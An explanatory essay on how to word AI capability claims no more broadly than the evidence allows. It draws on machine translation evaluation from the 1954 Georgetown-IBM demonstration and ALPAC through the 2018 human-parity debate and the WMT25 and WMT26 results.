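# Scoping broad AI capability claims: lessons from machine translation evaluation

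## What a translation test measures and what a capability claim says

Machine translation is the use of a computer program to turn text or speech in one human language into another. Researchers first demonstrated it publicly in 1954 and have been testing translation programs ever since, at first by reading the output and later with rating scales, trained annotators and scoring software. People use the results to support capability claims, which are statements that an AI system can, usually does, or cannot do some kind of task. A claim's scope is the range of systems, tasks, inputs and conditions it applies to, and to scope a claim is to word it exactly as broadly as the evidence allows. Translation is a good field for learning how to do this because for seventy years people have made broad claims from narrow tests, and others have later worked out what was wrong with those claims. AI developers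 and governments now have the same problem with higher-stakes claims.

### The terms of a translation test

The source text is the text the system has to translate. A language pair is a source and a target language in one direction, so English to Czech and Czech to English are two pairs, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. A domain is a kind of material, such as news, patents or social media posts. Testers often compare the system's output with a reference translation, usually made by a human translator.

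The oldest way to judge the output is to have people read it. On older scales, raters score adequacy (how much of the source's meaning comes through) and fluency (how well the translation reads in the target language) separately. Many researchers now prefer Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) or Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark each error and its severity. ESA annotators also give an overall score from 0 to 100. Automatic metrics are programs that score translations without a human rater. BLEU, from 2002, counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, while learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural models that predict human quality ratings.

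The best-known regular test is WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers collect new texts, teams run their systems on them, and people rate the results. WMT (2026) gave entrants from 18 June to 2 July to translate documents they had not seen before. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, which covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Teams submitted 36 of the systems, and the organisers collected the other 24 from large language models and online translation services. Human annotators rated the output for about half of the language pairs. Each domain had roughly 9,000 words of source text. The organisers first published a ranking from automatic metrics, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), and warned that it might favour certain kinds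 of system and that the human ranking would replace it. For 2026 they decided not to release an automatic ranking.

A translation test produces an average rating for particular outputs on particular texts. A capability claim is nearly always about the next document, and nobody has rated the system's translation of that document.

### The six parts of a claim

A capability claim has six parts: the system and its setup, the task, the range of inputs, the measure, the comparison or threshold, and the strength. The setup is everything around the model in a test, including prompts, tools, the number of attempts, and the time and computing power allowed. The measure is how outputs are scored, and the comparison or threshold sets how high a score must be to count as success.

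Capability claims differ in strength ("can", "usually does", "always does" or "cannot"), and each strength needs different evidence. A single real success is enough to support "can", at least for that input. "Usually does" requires a success rate on a fair sample of inputs. "Always does" and "cannot" are much harder to support because a tester can try only a limited number of inputs and attempts, and the next attempt could produce a counterexample to either claim.

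Leaving out part of a capability claim can make it too broad, and the WMT results for 2025 provide an example. Kocmi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The full claim is that this model, run as it was for WMT, translated documents in a handful of domains (including news, social media posts and speech transcripts) better on average than the other models did, as judged by professional annotators. Without the range of inputs, the claim becomes "Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best translation system", and a hospital might reasonably take that to cover discharge letters, which nobody tested. The organisers mention medicine, patents and law among the domains they could have used, but they deliberately picked ones that annotators without specialist training could judge.

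If a capability claim leaves out the comparison, "better than the other models" becomes "good". A ranking can't establish that a system is good, because some system ranks first even when all of them are bad. If the claim leaves out how strong the result was, a reader can easily mistake an average lead for a guarantee about each document.

### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian keyed in Russian sentences spelled in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. The *New York Times* reported it on the front page the next day. Cuthbert Hurd and Peter Sheridan of IBM had prepared the demonstration with Léon Dostert and Paul Garvin of Georgetown University. Hutchins (2004) pieced together what the program could do from contemporary and later accounts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in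 January 1954*.

The system had a dictionary of 250 items (word stems and endings) and six rules. The operator entered more than 60 sentences. Most were about organic chemistry, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes", and about 20 were on other subjects. The journalists much preferred the sentences on other subjects, and quoted "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

Each dictionary entry held one or two English equivalents and three codes. The first code determined which rule the program ran, and that rule searched neighbouring entries for particular values of the other codes. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". Its first code triggered a rule that chose between the two based on the next entry's code. In *ugla*, the next entry was the ending *-a*, whose code selected "angle". The ending then triggered its own rule, which supplied "of" and moved it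 in front of the noun. The program used steps like these to produce the sentence "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius".

So the program made real choices, but within tight limits, which Garvin later listed. Its rules searched only adjacent items, chose between at most two English equivalents, and swapped at most two neighbours. The dictionary stored whole verb forms such as "is determined", so the program needed no grammar of verbs. Michael Zarechnak, another member of the Georgetown group, pointed out that the sample had no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Hutchins concludes that the team wrote the dictionary entries and codes for the sentences outside chemistry specifically for the occasion.

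Then came the forecasts. Newspapers reported Dostert as predicting that "five, perhaps three, years hence" the electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact. One paper added that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words of free translation. (Nobody knows whether the reporters had Dostert's exact words.) Set side by side, the demonstration and the forecast look like this:

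| Part of the claim | The demonstration | The forecast |
|---|---|---|
| System and setup | An IBM 701 with 250 dictionary items and six rules, prepared with the test sentences in view | A future system, perhaps with 100 rules for 20,000 words |
| Task | Turning single Russian sentences into English | Converting meaning between several languages |
| Range of inputs | Some 60 sentences that the team chose, mostly on organic chemistry | "Important functional areas" of those languages |
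| Measure | Onlookers read the printout | None stated |
| Comparison or threshold | None stated | None stated |
| Strength | Did it, on these sentences | May well do it, in three to five years |

The test and the claim differ most in the range of inputs they cover. Hutchins argues that a bigger dictionary would have let the program handle more chemistry sentences, but only those that followed the patterns already in the sample, and many chemistry sentences do not. The Georgetown researchers discovered this themselves. When money for a full-scale project arrived in 1956, they examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

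The forecast also concerned a different system from the one demonstrated. A forecast is a claim about a program that does not exist yet, so evidence about the present program can support it only when combined with an account of how performance grows as people add words and rules. A single demonstration cannot show how fast performance grows. Because nobody had named a measure or a threshold, there was no agreed way to tell in 1957 or 1959 whether the forecast had come true.

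Claims can also understate a capability. The program assembled its output from stems and endings, and the rules behind the chemistry sentences had some generality, so the rival researchers who suspected it of fetching whole English sentences from memory were unfair to it. A fair claim in 1954 would have been that the program could translate short affirmative Russian statements about organic chemistry into readable English if they followed one of a few set patterns and used words in its dictionary. At least one writer at the time, Neil Macdonald, came close to this. In the magazine *Computers and Automation*, he called the 250 words and six structures "simply a 'Kitty Hawk' flight", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and warned that a vast amount of work remained.

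### One sentence against fully automatic translation

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimates that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working full-time on machine translation, at a cost of about three million dollars a year. In 1952, by his own reckoning, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who had spent more than half his time on the subject. After visiting almost all the major American groups, he reported that many were still aiming at what he called fully automatic, high quality translation. "Fully automatic" meant that no human edited the output, and "high quality" meant the standard of an average qualified translator. He noted that such a translator also makes mistakes and that he was "comparing averages only".

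Bar-Hillel's appendix *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) argues against this aim with an example. A boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader of English understands it as the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity, but a translator into most other languages has to choose between the two meanings. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer identify the right one.

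The usual answer at the time was to give the program more context. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge to the text, in this case that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. He added that a program relying on neighbouring words would interpret "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" and, for the same reason, incorrectly in "The inkstand was in the pen".

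When he put this to colleagues, they tended to ask why one could not simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know indefinitely many facts because they infer them as needed. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer things as people do.

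If a program mistranslates the pen sentence, it does not translate every sentence that a competent human can. The sentence is a good counterexample because it also comes with a reason for the failure, and that reason applies to any program that picks meanings from nearby words alone.

The pen sentence cannot refute a claim about what machines "usually" do. Bar-Hillel's own standard compared the average machine translation with that of the average human translator. Showing that a machine must fall short of it requires knowing how often sentences of this kind occur and how often human translators make mistakes. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how frequent such sentences were, and accepted that some scientific articles might contain none. He argued that as long as they occurred sometimes, a service claiming human quality would need a human editor. That conclusion follows if the standard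 is freedom from a certain kind of error, but not if it is an average. He also estimated, "rather dogmatically" in his own words, that the methods of 1960 left at least five or six words in a typical twenty-word Russian scientific sentence with several possible English renderings. He had not counted, but a count supporting that estimate would have been much stronger evidence against the systems of the day than the pen sentence.

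Nor can a sentence show what programs that nobody has written will be unable to do. Bar-Hillel's claim about "imaginable" programs rested entirely on his judgement that machines would never have the necessary knowledge, and large language models have since acquired a great deal of such knowledge from text. In a later article, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of autonomous machine translation, even of scientific material, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that strong, as it is for a claim that a system always succeeds. Kocmi and colleagues report that in 2025 human reference translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Even if there are doubts about the particular human translations in that comparison, the result is more than enough to refute "never approach".

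### How ALPAC rated translations, and what it concluded

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation on the machine translation research they were funding. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is remembered mostly for its verdict, but the committee also noticed that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation". One of its members, John B. Carroll of Harvard, ran an experiment to develop one. According to Hutchins (1996), Carroll's appendix had as much impact as the report itself.

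Carroll took six English translations of passages from a Russian book called *Machine and Thought*, three by humans and three by machines. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. Raters judged the translations on intelligibility, using a nine-point scale from "Hopelessly unintelligible" to "Perfectly clear and intelligible", and on fidelity to the original. To judge fidelity, a rater got what meaning he could from the translated sentence, then read the original and scored how much it added, so a high score meant the translation had lost a lot.

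Of the 36 raters, 18 knew scientific Russian and compared the translation with the original. The other 18 were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and compared it with a careful English reference translation. Carroll assigned the materials so that no rater rated two translations of the same sentence. The raters knew that some of the translations came from machines but not which ones.

For intelligibility, the undergraduates gave the human translations averages of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The six ranked in almost exactly the same order on fidelity. All three machine translations were significantly worse than all three human ones. But individual sentences varied so much that some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, and Carroll concluded that a reliable average needs a fairly large sample. This overlap is also relevant to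 the 1954 demonstration, because anyone free to choose the sentences could have picked a handful from this experiment that made the machines look better than the translators.

One book is weak evidence about scientific translation in general, but ALPAC had other evidence. In a separate study by the American Institutes for Research, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics documents were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. In the earth sciences the figures were 16, 21 and 25 percent. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output but needed human editors to do it, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In the committee's own small trial, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they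 were translating from scratch or correcting machine output.

The committee's main conclusion is a good example of how to word a negative claim, because it specifies the task, the range of inputs and the absence of human help. The committee defined machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable source text to useful target text, without human translation or editing. "In this context", it wrote, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text", and it saw none in immediate prospect. A footnote acknowledges that several experiments had produced excellent output from "simple or selected text", but gives this little weight. The committee was more guarded about the future than Bar-Hillel. It thought it "very unlikely" that machine translation would arrive quickly, but could not rule it out. Nelson (1967), covering the report for the journal *Science*, included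 the committee's definition alongside its verdict, which most press coverage of capability claims does not do.

The word "useful" is imprecise. By the committee's arithmetic, unedited machine output saved money on a document with up to 17 readers and lost money on one with more, because each reader took longer to get through it. The same output was therefore worth having for one analyst but not for a whole agency. The committee replied that few translations had so few readers, which is a fair point about the government's translations in the 1960s but does not settle what counts as useful elsewhere.

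The report also prints some of the 1954 sentences after samples from four systems of the mid-1960s, and notes that the earlier output is more readable. Hutchins calls this comparison invalid because the 1954 program was a showcase for a few prepared sentences, while the later systems were translating a real article about space biology. He is right, though a little hard on ALPAC, which did label the old sentences as simple or selected and described such results as "deceptively encouraging". Still, the comparison misleadingly suggests that ten years of work had made translation worse. The range of inputs had changed, so the two sets of output could not show whether translation had improved or declined.

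The committee recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science. It put practical methods for evaluating translations first on its list of ways to improve translation itself. The six parts of a claim also apply to tests of other abilities, and two kinds of AI test raise the same difficulties on a larger scale. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into protected computer networks. A general-competence evaluation tests how well a system performs across many kinds of task, and people draw conclusions about its overall ability from the results.

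## Choosing the human comparison: the 2018 parity claim

The phrase "as good as a human translator" doesn't specify which human. In Carroll's experiment for ALPAC, one of the three human translations scored clearly lower than the other two, so a system could have matched it and still fallen well short of the others. The result also depends on who judges the translations and how much of the text they see. The best-known claim of human parity, meaning output as good as that of human professionals, depended on choices like these. Researchers at Microsoft made the claim in March 2018 about translating news from Chinese to English.

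### What the Microsoft team tested

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, start from an intuitive definition: a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation and a human's to be equivalent. They then swap this for a statistical definition that covers a whole test set. A machine reaches parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give its translations and the scores they give the human ones. (A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, by convention less than 5 percent of the time.)

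The test set was WMT's 2017 collection of 2,001 Chinese news sentences, half of which had been translated from English. The team distrusted the English reference translation that came with it, so they paid an agency for a new one and told the translators to work from scratch, without online translation tools. They also ordered a post-edited version, in which people corrected the output of Google Translate. Raters scored these three human versions alongside three variants of Microsoft's research system, the Sogou system that did best at WMT in 2017, and the ordinary online services of Microsoft and Google.

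The raters were bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round. A rater saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The team mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch people who weren't paying attention. To put harsh and generous raters on the same footing, they also converted scores into standard deviations above or below the rater's own average. The main results, for one sample of sentences that raters scored in three rounds, were these:

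| Translation | Average score (0 to 100) | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Combo-6, Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| Agency translation from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Post-edited Google Translate | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Sogou | 62.3 | -0.094 |
| WMT's original human reference | 62.1 | -0.115 |
| Microsoft's online service | 56.0 | -0.398 |
| Google's online service | 54.1 | -0.468 |

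The difference between Combo-6 and the agency translation was not significant, so Combo-6 had reached parity as the team defined it.

Hassan and colleagues cautioned that parity did not mean error-free output, that they had measured it against one particular set of human translations, and that it would not automatically carry over to other language pairs or kinds of text. Their abstract makes the claim with far less qualification: "the translation quality is at human parity when compared to professional human translations". Someone who reads only that sentence will probably think of quality in general and professionals in general. They may also think of Microsoft's own translation service, which scored far below Combo-6, a research setup that pooled eight candidate translations from each of nine models and picked the best by re-scoring them.

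With all six parts included, the claim would be roughly that when crowd workers judged isolated news sentences for accuracy, their average scores for a combination of nine research models did not differ significantly from those for one agency's translation. That was still an impressive result for 2018. The team released their data so that others could check it, and two groups soon did.

### Professional translators and whole articles

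Researchers use crowd workers because they are cheap, and published studies had supported the practice by showing that crowd ratings matched those of experts. But those studies used older, weaker translation systems, and most of the "experts" were people who build such systems rather than professional translators.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, asked two professional Chinese-to-English translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank three English versions (the agency's, Combo-6's and Google's) of each of 299 sentences. The sentences came from 41 articles that journalists had written in Chinese, and the raters could see the Chinese sentences before and after each one. The team converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating players from records of who beat whom. The professionals' rankings gave the agency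 translation a score of 2.247 and Combo-6 1.197, a significant difference. The language-technology researchers' rankings gave scores of 1.324 and 0.940, and that difference was not significant.

The professionals also agreed with one another more than the researchers did. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.254, compared with 0.130 for the researchers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are low, which is typical when people compare good translations.

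Five raters is a very small sample. All three researchers were also native speakers of Chinese, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English, so native language might explain part of the gap. But Toral and colleagues point to an earlier project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers likewise rated machine output higher than professionals did and corrected very little of it.

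Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether seeing whole articles changed raters' judgments. Combo-6 translated each sentence without seeing the rest of the article, as nearly all systems did then. The human translators had the whole article, but raters who see sentences in random order can't give them credit for using it. Läubli and his co-authors hired professional translators with at least three years' experience and showed them the agency's version and Combo-6's side by side, without saying which was which. Each rater judged some isolated sentences and some complete articles. One group also saw the Chinese and chose the version that expressed its meaning more adequately, while the other saw only the English and chose the better text.

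The group's later paper with Toral's team, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), gives the percentages for adequacy:

| What raters saw | Preferred Combo-6 | Tie | Preferred the human | Non-tied votes for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | 86 of 189 |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | 104 of 178 |

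For example, in an article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Combo-6 called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only the sentence containing "WeChat Move" may have no reason to object to it, but a reader of the whole article will think there are three apps.

The researchers used a sign test to check whether preferences like these could be due to chance. The test drops the ties and treats each remaining vote as a coin toss. If raters had no preference, the human would get about half of the 189 votes on sentences, or 94.5, with a standard deviation of about 6.9 (half the square root of 189). The human got 86, which is 8.5 fewer than expected, and tosses of a fair coin would land at least that far from the expected count, in either direction, about 24 percent of the time. So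 the sentence votes are no evidence of a preference either way. For whole articles, the expected count is 89 and the standard deviation is about 6.7. The human got 104 votes, 15 more than expected, and tosses of a fair coin would land at least that far from the expected count only about 3 percent of the time.

It would be a mistake to conclude that context matters just because one of these results is significant and the other isn't. Two results can fall on either side of the 5 percent line and hardly differ. The proper check is to compare them directly. The human won 45.5 percent of the non-tied votes on sentences and 58.4 percent on articles, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. (This treats all the votes as independent, which is slightly generous, because more than one rater judged the same text.)

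The raters who saw only the English preferred the human translation even for isolated sentences, by 106 votes to 66, and for articles by 99 to 44. This surprised Läubli and colleagues, because fluency was supposed to be the great strength of the new neural systems. They suggest that the adequacy raters, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have been more forgiving of English that stuck closely to the Chinese. Microsoft's raters used the slider to score only meaning, so the 2018 claim covered only the part of quality on which the machine did best.

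Läubli and colleagues say that their study was not a direct replication and that a different result would not mean that either team had made an error. Crowd workers could not tell Combo-6's translations from the agency's when they scored sentences for accuracy, but professionals could when they read whole articles. People read news as articles, so the second comparison is much closer to what most readers would take "human parity" to mean.

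### No significant difference is not the same as equality

A significance test starts by assuming that two things are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data give strong grounds to. If they don't, the things may be equal, or the test may have been too small or too noisy to detect the difference. The Microsoft definition counts both cases as parity, so a bad test makes parity easier to reach. Almost any system would reach it in a test with ten ratings from careless raters.

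In the Microsoft data, the difference between Combo-6 and the post-edited version was not significant in the second and third rounds, with roughly 600 scores per translation, but it was significant when the team pooled three rounds of ratings. The translations were the same throughout, so the pair stopped being at parity only because there were more ratings.

All three rounds in the pooled table used the same sample of sentences and nearly the same raters, so pooling them reduces the noise from raters' moods but adds no evidence about other sentences. The team also ran one round on each of three fresh samples. In all three, the agency translation scored above every version of the research system. It scored 0.212 against 0.177 for Combo-6 on one sample, 0.251 against 0.147 on another and 0.254 against 0.179 on the last. None of these differences was significant, and three out of three is weak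 evidence, since it would happen by chance one time in eight. Still, Combo-6 beat the agency in only one of the six rounds, and its lead in that round was large enough to put it first in the pooled table.

Läubli and colleagues note that the word "parity" may lead people to expect evidence of equivalence. To supply that evidence, a researcher has to turn the burden of proof around and run an equivalence test, which goes as follows:

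1. Before collecting data, decide how big a difference would be too small to matter. This is the margin. For votes, it might be that the human wins between 45 and 55 percent.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true share of 45 percent or less, and separately whether they rule out 55 percent or more.
3. Claim equivalence only if they rule out both. In practice this means that a 90 percent confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) has to lie entirely inside the margin.

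For the sentence votes, the human's share is 45.5 percent, with a 90 percent interval from about 39.5 to 51.5. The lower end is outside the margin, so the votes don't establish equivalence, even though the sign test found no difference. They are compatible with a true preference for the machine of about 60 to 40. Even if raters had no preference, a tester would need about 860 non-tied votes for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence at this margin.

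Arguably, Microsoft only needed to show that its system was no worse than the human. This is a claim of non-inferiority, and testing it requires only the upper limit of the interval. The votes on isolated sentences support the claim, because their upper limit of 51.5 percent is below 55. The votes on whole articles don't support it, because their interval runs from about 52 to 64.5 percent. That range excludes an even split and is consistent with readers preferring the human by a wide margin.

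Choosing the margin is the hard part, because statistics can't determine how much worse a translation can be before the difference matters. A few percentage points might be acceptable for browsing foreign news but not for a contract. Having to write down the margin in advance at least makes testers think about who will use the output.

### Which human translation?

The Microsoft table contains three human translations, and the result depends on which one counts as "human". Combo-6 tied with the agency's version. It easily beat WMT's original reference, which Sogou also beat narrowly, so a team that used the reference supplied with the test set could have announced that machines were better than people. Hassan and colleagues deserve credit for noticing that this reference was poor and paying for a better one.

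The size of the improvement is disputed. Toral and colleagues had native speakers of English and Chinese review the new translation, and they found wrong prepositions, mistranslations and missing words. One sentence begins "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and another misspells Los Angeles. For some of these sentences, both professional raters ranked the agency's version below Combo-6's. Many of the examples come from the half of the test set that was originally written in English, where the agency was working from Chinese that was already faulty. Toral and colleagues suspect that inexperienced translators produced the agency's version, or that someone post-edited machine output despite the instructions. If they are right, the 2018 test compared Combo-6 with rather weak professional work, and Combo-6 still lost when professionals did the judging.

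A better agency would not necessarily have widened the gap. For their 2020 paper, Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation from a different agency, with a native English speaker to check it afterwards. When raters compared the two human translations of whole articles for adequacy, they preferred the first by 64 percent to 27. The editing seems to have made the English smoother by dropping some of the content. In a sample of 150 sentences, the second agency left out part of the meaning in 62 and the first agency in 22, while the machine system, Combo-6, fell between them with 34.

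This second translation also complicates the finding about context. When raters compared it with Combo-6 for adequacy, they preferred the human translation by 50 percent to 41 on whole articles, a difference that is not significant. The paper also describes the preference on isolated sentences as not significant, but its reported figures, 46.6 percent to 34.6 over 416 ratings, clearly favor the human translation by the same sign test. Among ratings that expressed a preference, the human translation's share was about 57 percent on sentences and 55 percent on articles. Context therefore made no visible difference here, whereas it had reversed the result with the first agency's translation. It is hard to doubt that some errors show up only across sentences, but how much context changes the scores evidently depends on which human translation is used.

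Hassan and colleagues also counted errors in 500 sentences from Combo-6 and found wrong words in 7.64 percent of them. One of Läubli's co-authors, who is bilingual, used an expanded version of the same categories, read the sentences in context, and found wrong words in 85 of 150 Combo-6 sentences, or 57 percent. The samples differed, but a gap that size mostly reflects how strict the annotator was. The same annotator found wrong words in 51 of the first agency's 150 sentences. Counting errors of every kind, 118 of Combo-6's sentences had at least one, against 81 and 103 for the two agencies. A machine's error rate therefore means little until the same person has applied the same standard to a human's work, without knowing which is which.

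The quality of human translation also depends on the translator's circumstances. Läubli and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention and do better work when, for example, their reputation depends on it. "Professional human translation" covers everything from a rushed job on a news site to a contract that two lawyers have checked. Anyone claiming parity should say where in this range the human translations fall. A test with two or more independent human translations is also much better than a test with one, because the differences between them give readers a sense of how much variation is normal.

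### From parity to "better than human"

A stronger result soon followed at WMT 2018, where the best English-to-Czech system scored significantly higher than the human reference translation. The organisers warned against taking this as evidence of parity and wrote that WMT's evaluation method would need updating for languages with plenty of training data.

WMT changed its evaluation the next year, using only texts originally written in the source language and letting raters see the surrounding document. According to Läubli and colleagues, the human translation into Czech now scored significantly higher than the system that had beaten it in 2018. Its lead in standardised scores was 11 to 22 percent when raters judged segments alone, 24 percent when they could see the document, and 39 percent when they rated documents as wholes. The texts were also new in 2019, which complicates comparison with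 2018, but the three 2019 figures don't depend on that comparison and point the same way as the experiment with Chinese news. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) responded to other claims of parity and better-than-human results at WMT 2019.

### Human translations at WMT25

By 2025 systems were far stronger, and WMT had addressed two of the main objections to the 2018 test by using original source texts rather than translations and by showing raters whole documents. The human translation missed the top group in nine of 15 language pairs, and in each of those at least one machine ranked higher, sometimes by a lot. For English to Russian, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4 out of 100 and the human translation scored 70.5. The human translation did better for English to Icelandic, scoring 87.5 to Gemini's 77.6.

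The objection about raters still has some force. WMT's sponsors supplied different kinds of annotator for different languages, and the profiles and rankings that Kocmi and colleagues report line up in a striking way:

| Annotators | Language pairs | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | English to Chinese, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese | 5 of 6 (all but English to Chinese) |
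| Linguists, annotators, researchers and students at Charles University | English to Czech; Czech to German and Ukrainian | 0 of 3 |
| A paid crowd of bilingual speakers | English to Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian | 1 of 6 (Egyptian Arabic) |

This looks a lot like what Toral and colleagues found in 2018, when professionals saw a difference that others missed. But it could easily have another cause, because each group of annotators worked on different languages, different agencies had translated the texts, and translation systems have had less Icelandic and Estonian text to train on than Russian. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same translations to both kinds of rater.

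In a small check of this sort for Serbian, a translation researcher with experience of human translation re-annotated 40 documents, marking exceptionally idiomatic passages as well as errors. Ordinary ESA cannot reward such passages, so a dull translation can score as well as a beautiful one if both are correct. The researcher concluded that the official ratings might have undervalued the human translation, but still found it clearly worse than Gemini's.

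Kocmi and colleagues caution that agencies prepared the human translations for a test, and that these did not necessarily go through the editing that a sworn translation or a published novel gets. WMT had also deliberately picked difficult texts. A fair reading is that in 2025 the best systems outscored an ordinary agency translation of general texts for most of the language pairs tested, and that this held up when raters could see whole documents. WMT25 did not test whether the systems would beat a careful professional working with an editor.

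Gemini also won for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya. It scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, a statistically significant difference by WMT's test. On the other pairs that WMT scored this way, human translations got between 70.5 and 92.6, and Kocmi and colleagues call the quality for Maasai "largely unusable". Without that context, the result could be misread as showing that AI translates into Maasai better than people do.

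The 9.6 may mean that the agency delivered a terrible translation, in which case beating it is no achievement, or that the translation was fine and the ratings were at fault. The four Maasai annotators agreed with one another less than the annotators for any other language pair with a reported figure, with a correlation of 0.17 on the texts they all rated. If their scores can't identify a good human translation, they can't identify a good machine translation either. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and neither explanation supports a claim that Gemini can translate into Maasai. A comparison with humans is informative only if the humans can do the task. A tester has to establish that separately, for instance by asking Maasai speakers to answer questions about a text after reading the translation.

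### What was left to compare with in 2026

One of the largest changes WMT planned for 2026 was a switch to contrastive rating. In the version it adopted, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators score several translations of the same text side by side. This should combine some of the benefits of two earlier methods. Ranking translations side by side, as Läubli and Toral did, produces better agreement among raters but doesn't show how far apart the translations are, while scoring them one at a time shows the distance but makes small differences easy to miss. However, the contrastive score for a human translation may depend on which translations appear next to it. Hassan and colleagues had already warned that the set of systems in a test affects how good each one seems, and for that reason refused to compare scores between rounds.

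Human translations were becoming scarce. For its companion task on automatic scoring, WMT announced that any references would be machine output, either post-edited by people or selected and reviewed automatically. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes building "pseudo-references" of the second kind for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human or post-edited reference. Seven models translated each document, automatic metrics helped to choose among the translations, and GPT-5.5 repaired a few.

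Pseudo-references can work well for ranking machine translation systems. Using 1,363 segments that a human had also translated from scratch, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems twice, first by how closely their wording matched the pseudo-references and then by how closely it matched the human translation. They compared both rankings with the one from human raters, using a measure on which 1 means identical order. The ranking based on pseudo-references scored 0.83, and the one based on the human translation scored 0.82.

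A parity claim uses the human translation differently, as one of the translations being compared. Pseudo-references can't replace it, because they are selected from other machines' output and the comparison would then include no human translation. Post-edited translations can't fully replace it either. If one of them beats a system's output, that shows an editor can improve on a machine's draft, but not what a translator would have written alone.

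Human translations made from scratch can rank very differently from post-edited ones, which people make by correcting a machine draft. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to grade other systems' output) that ranked all the entries. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 over six language pairs, the best of any entry, while translations from scratch averaged 13.3 over seven. These ranks are a model's estimates of quality, and the paper offers two explanations that can't be told apart without human ratings. Post-edited text may really be more polished, or the judge may favor translations that follow the structure of the source, as post-edited machine output tends to, and mark down the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. In Microsoft's 2017 material, where the machine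 draft came from a much weaker Google Translate, crowd workers ranked the translations from scratch above the post-edited ones.

### Human baselines for other tasks

Developers make the same kind of comparison when they test AI systems on programming, medical diagnosis or exam questions. They call the people's results a human baseline, and it can have all the same flaws as the 2018 comparison. A developer who reports that a model "outperforms experts" should say how they chose the experts, how many there were, and whether they do this work for a living. Readers also need to know how much time the experts had, what they were paid, and whether they could look things up. As with the translators who could read the whole article, people may depend on something that the test takes away, so the test understates their usual ability.

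It also helps to report the spread among the humans, not just their average. A model that beats the average of ten doctors may still be worse than four of them, which matters to a patient who can choose a doctor. If the claim is that the model is *as good as* the experts, the developer needs to set a margin and have enough data to rule out any larger difference.

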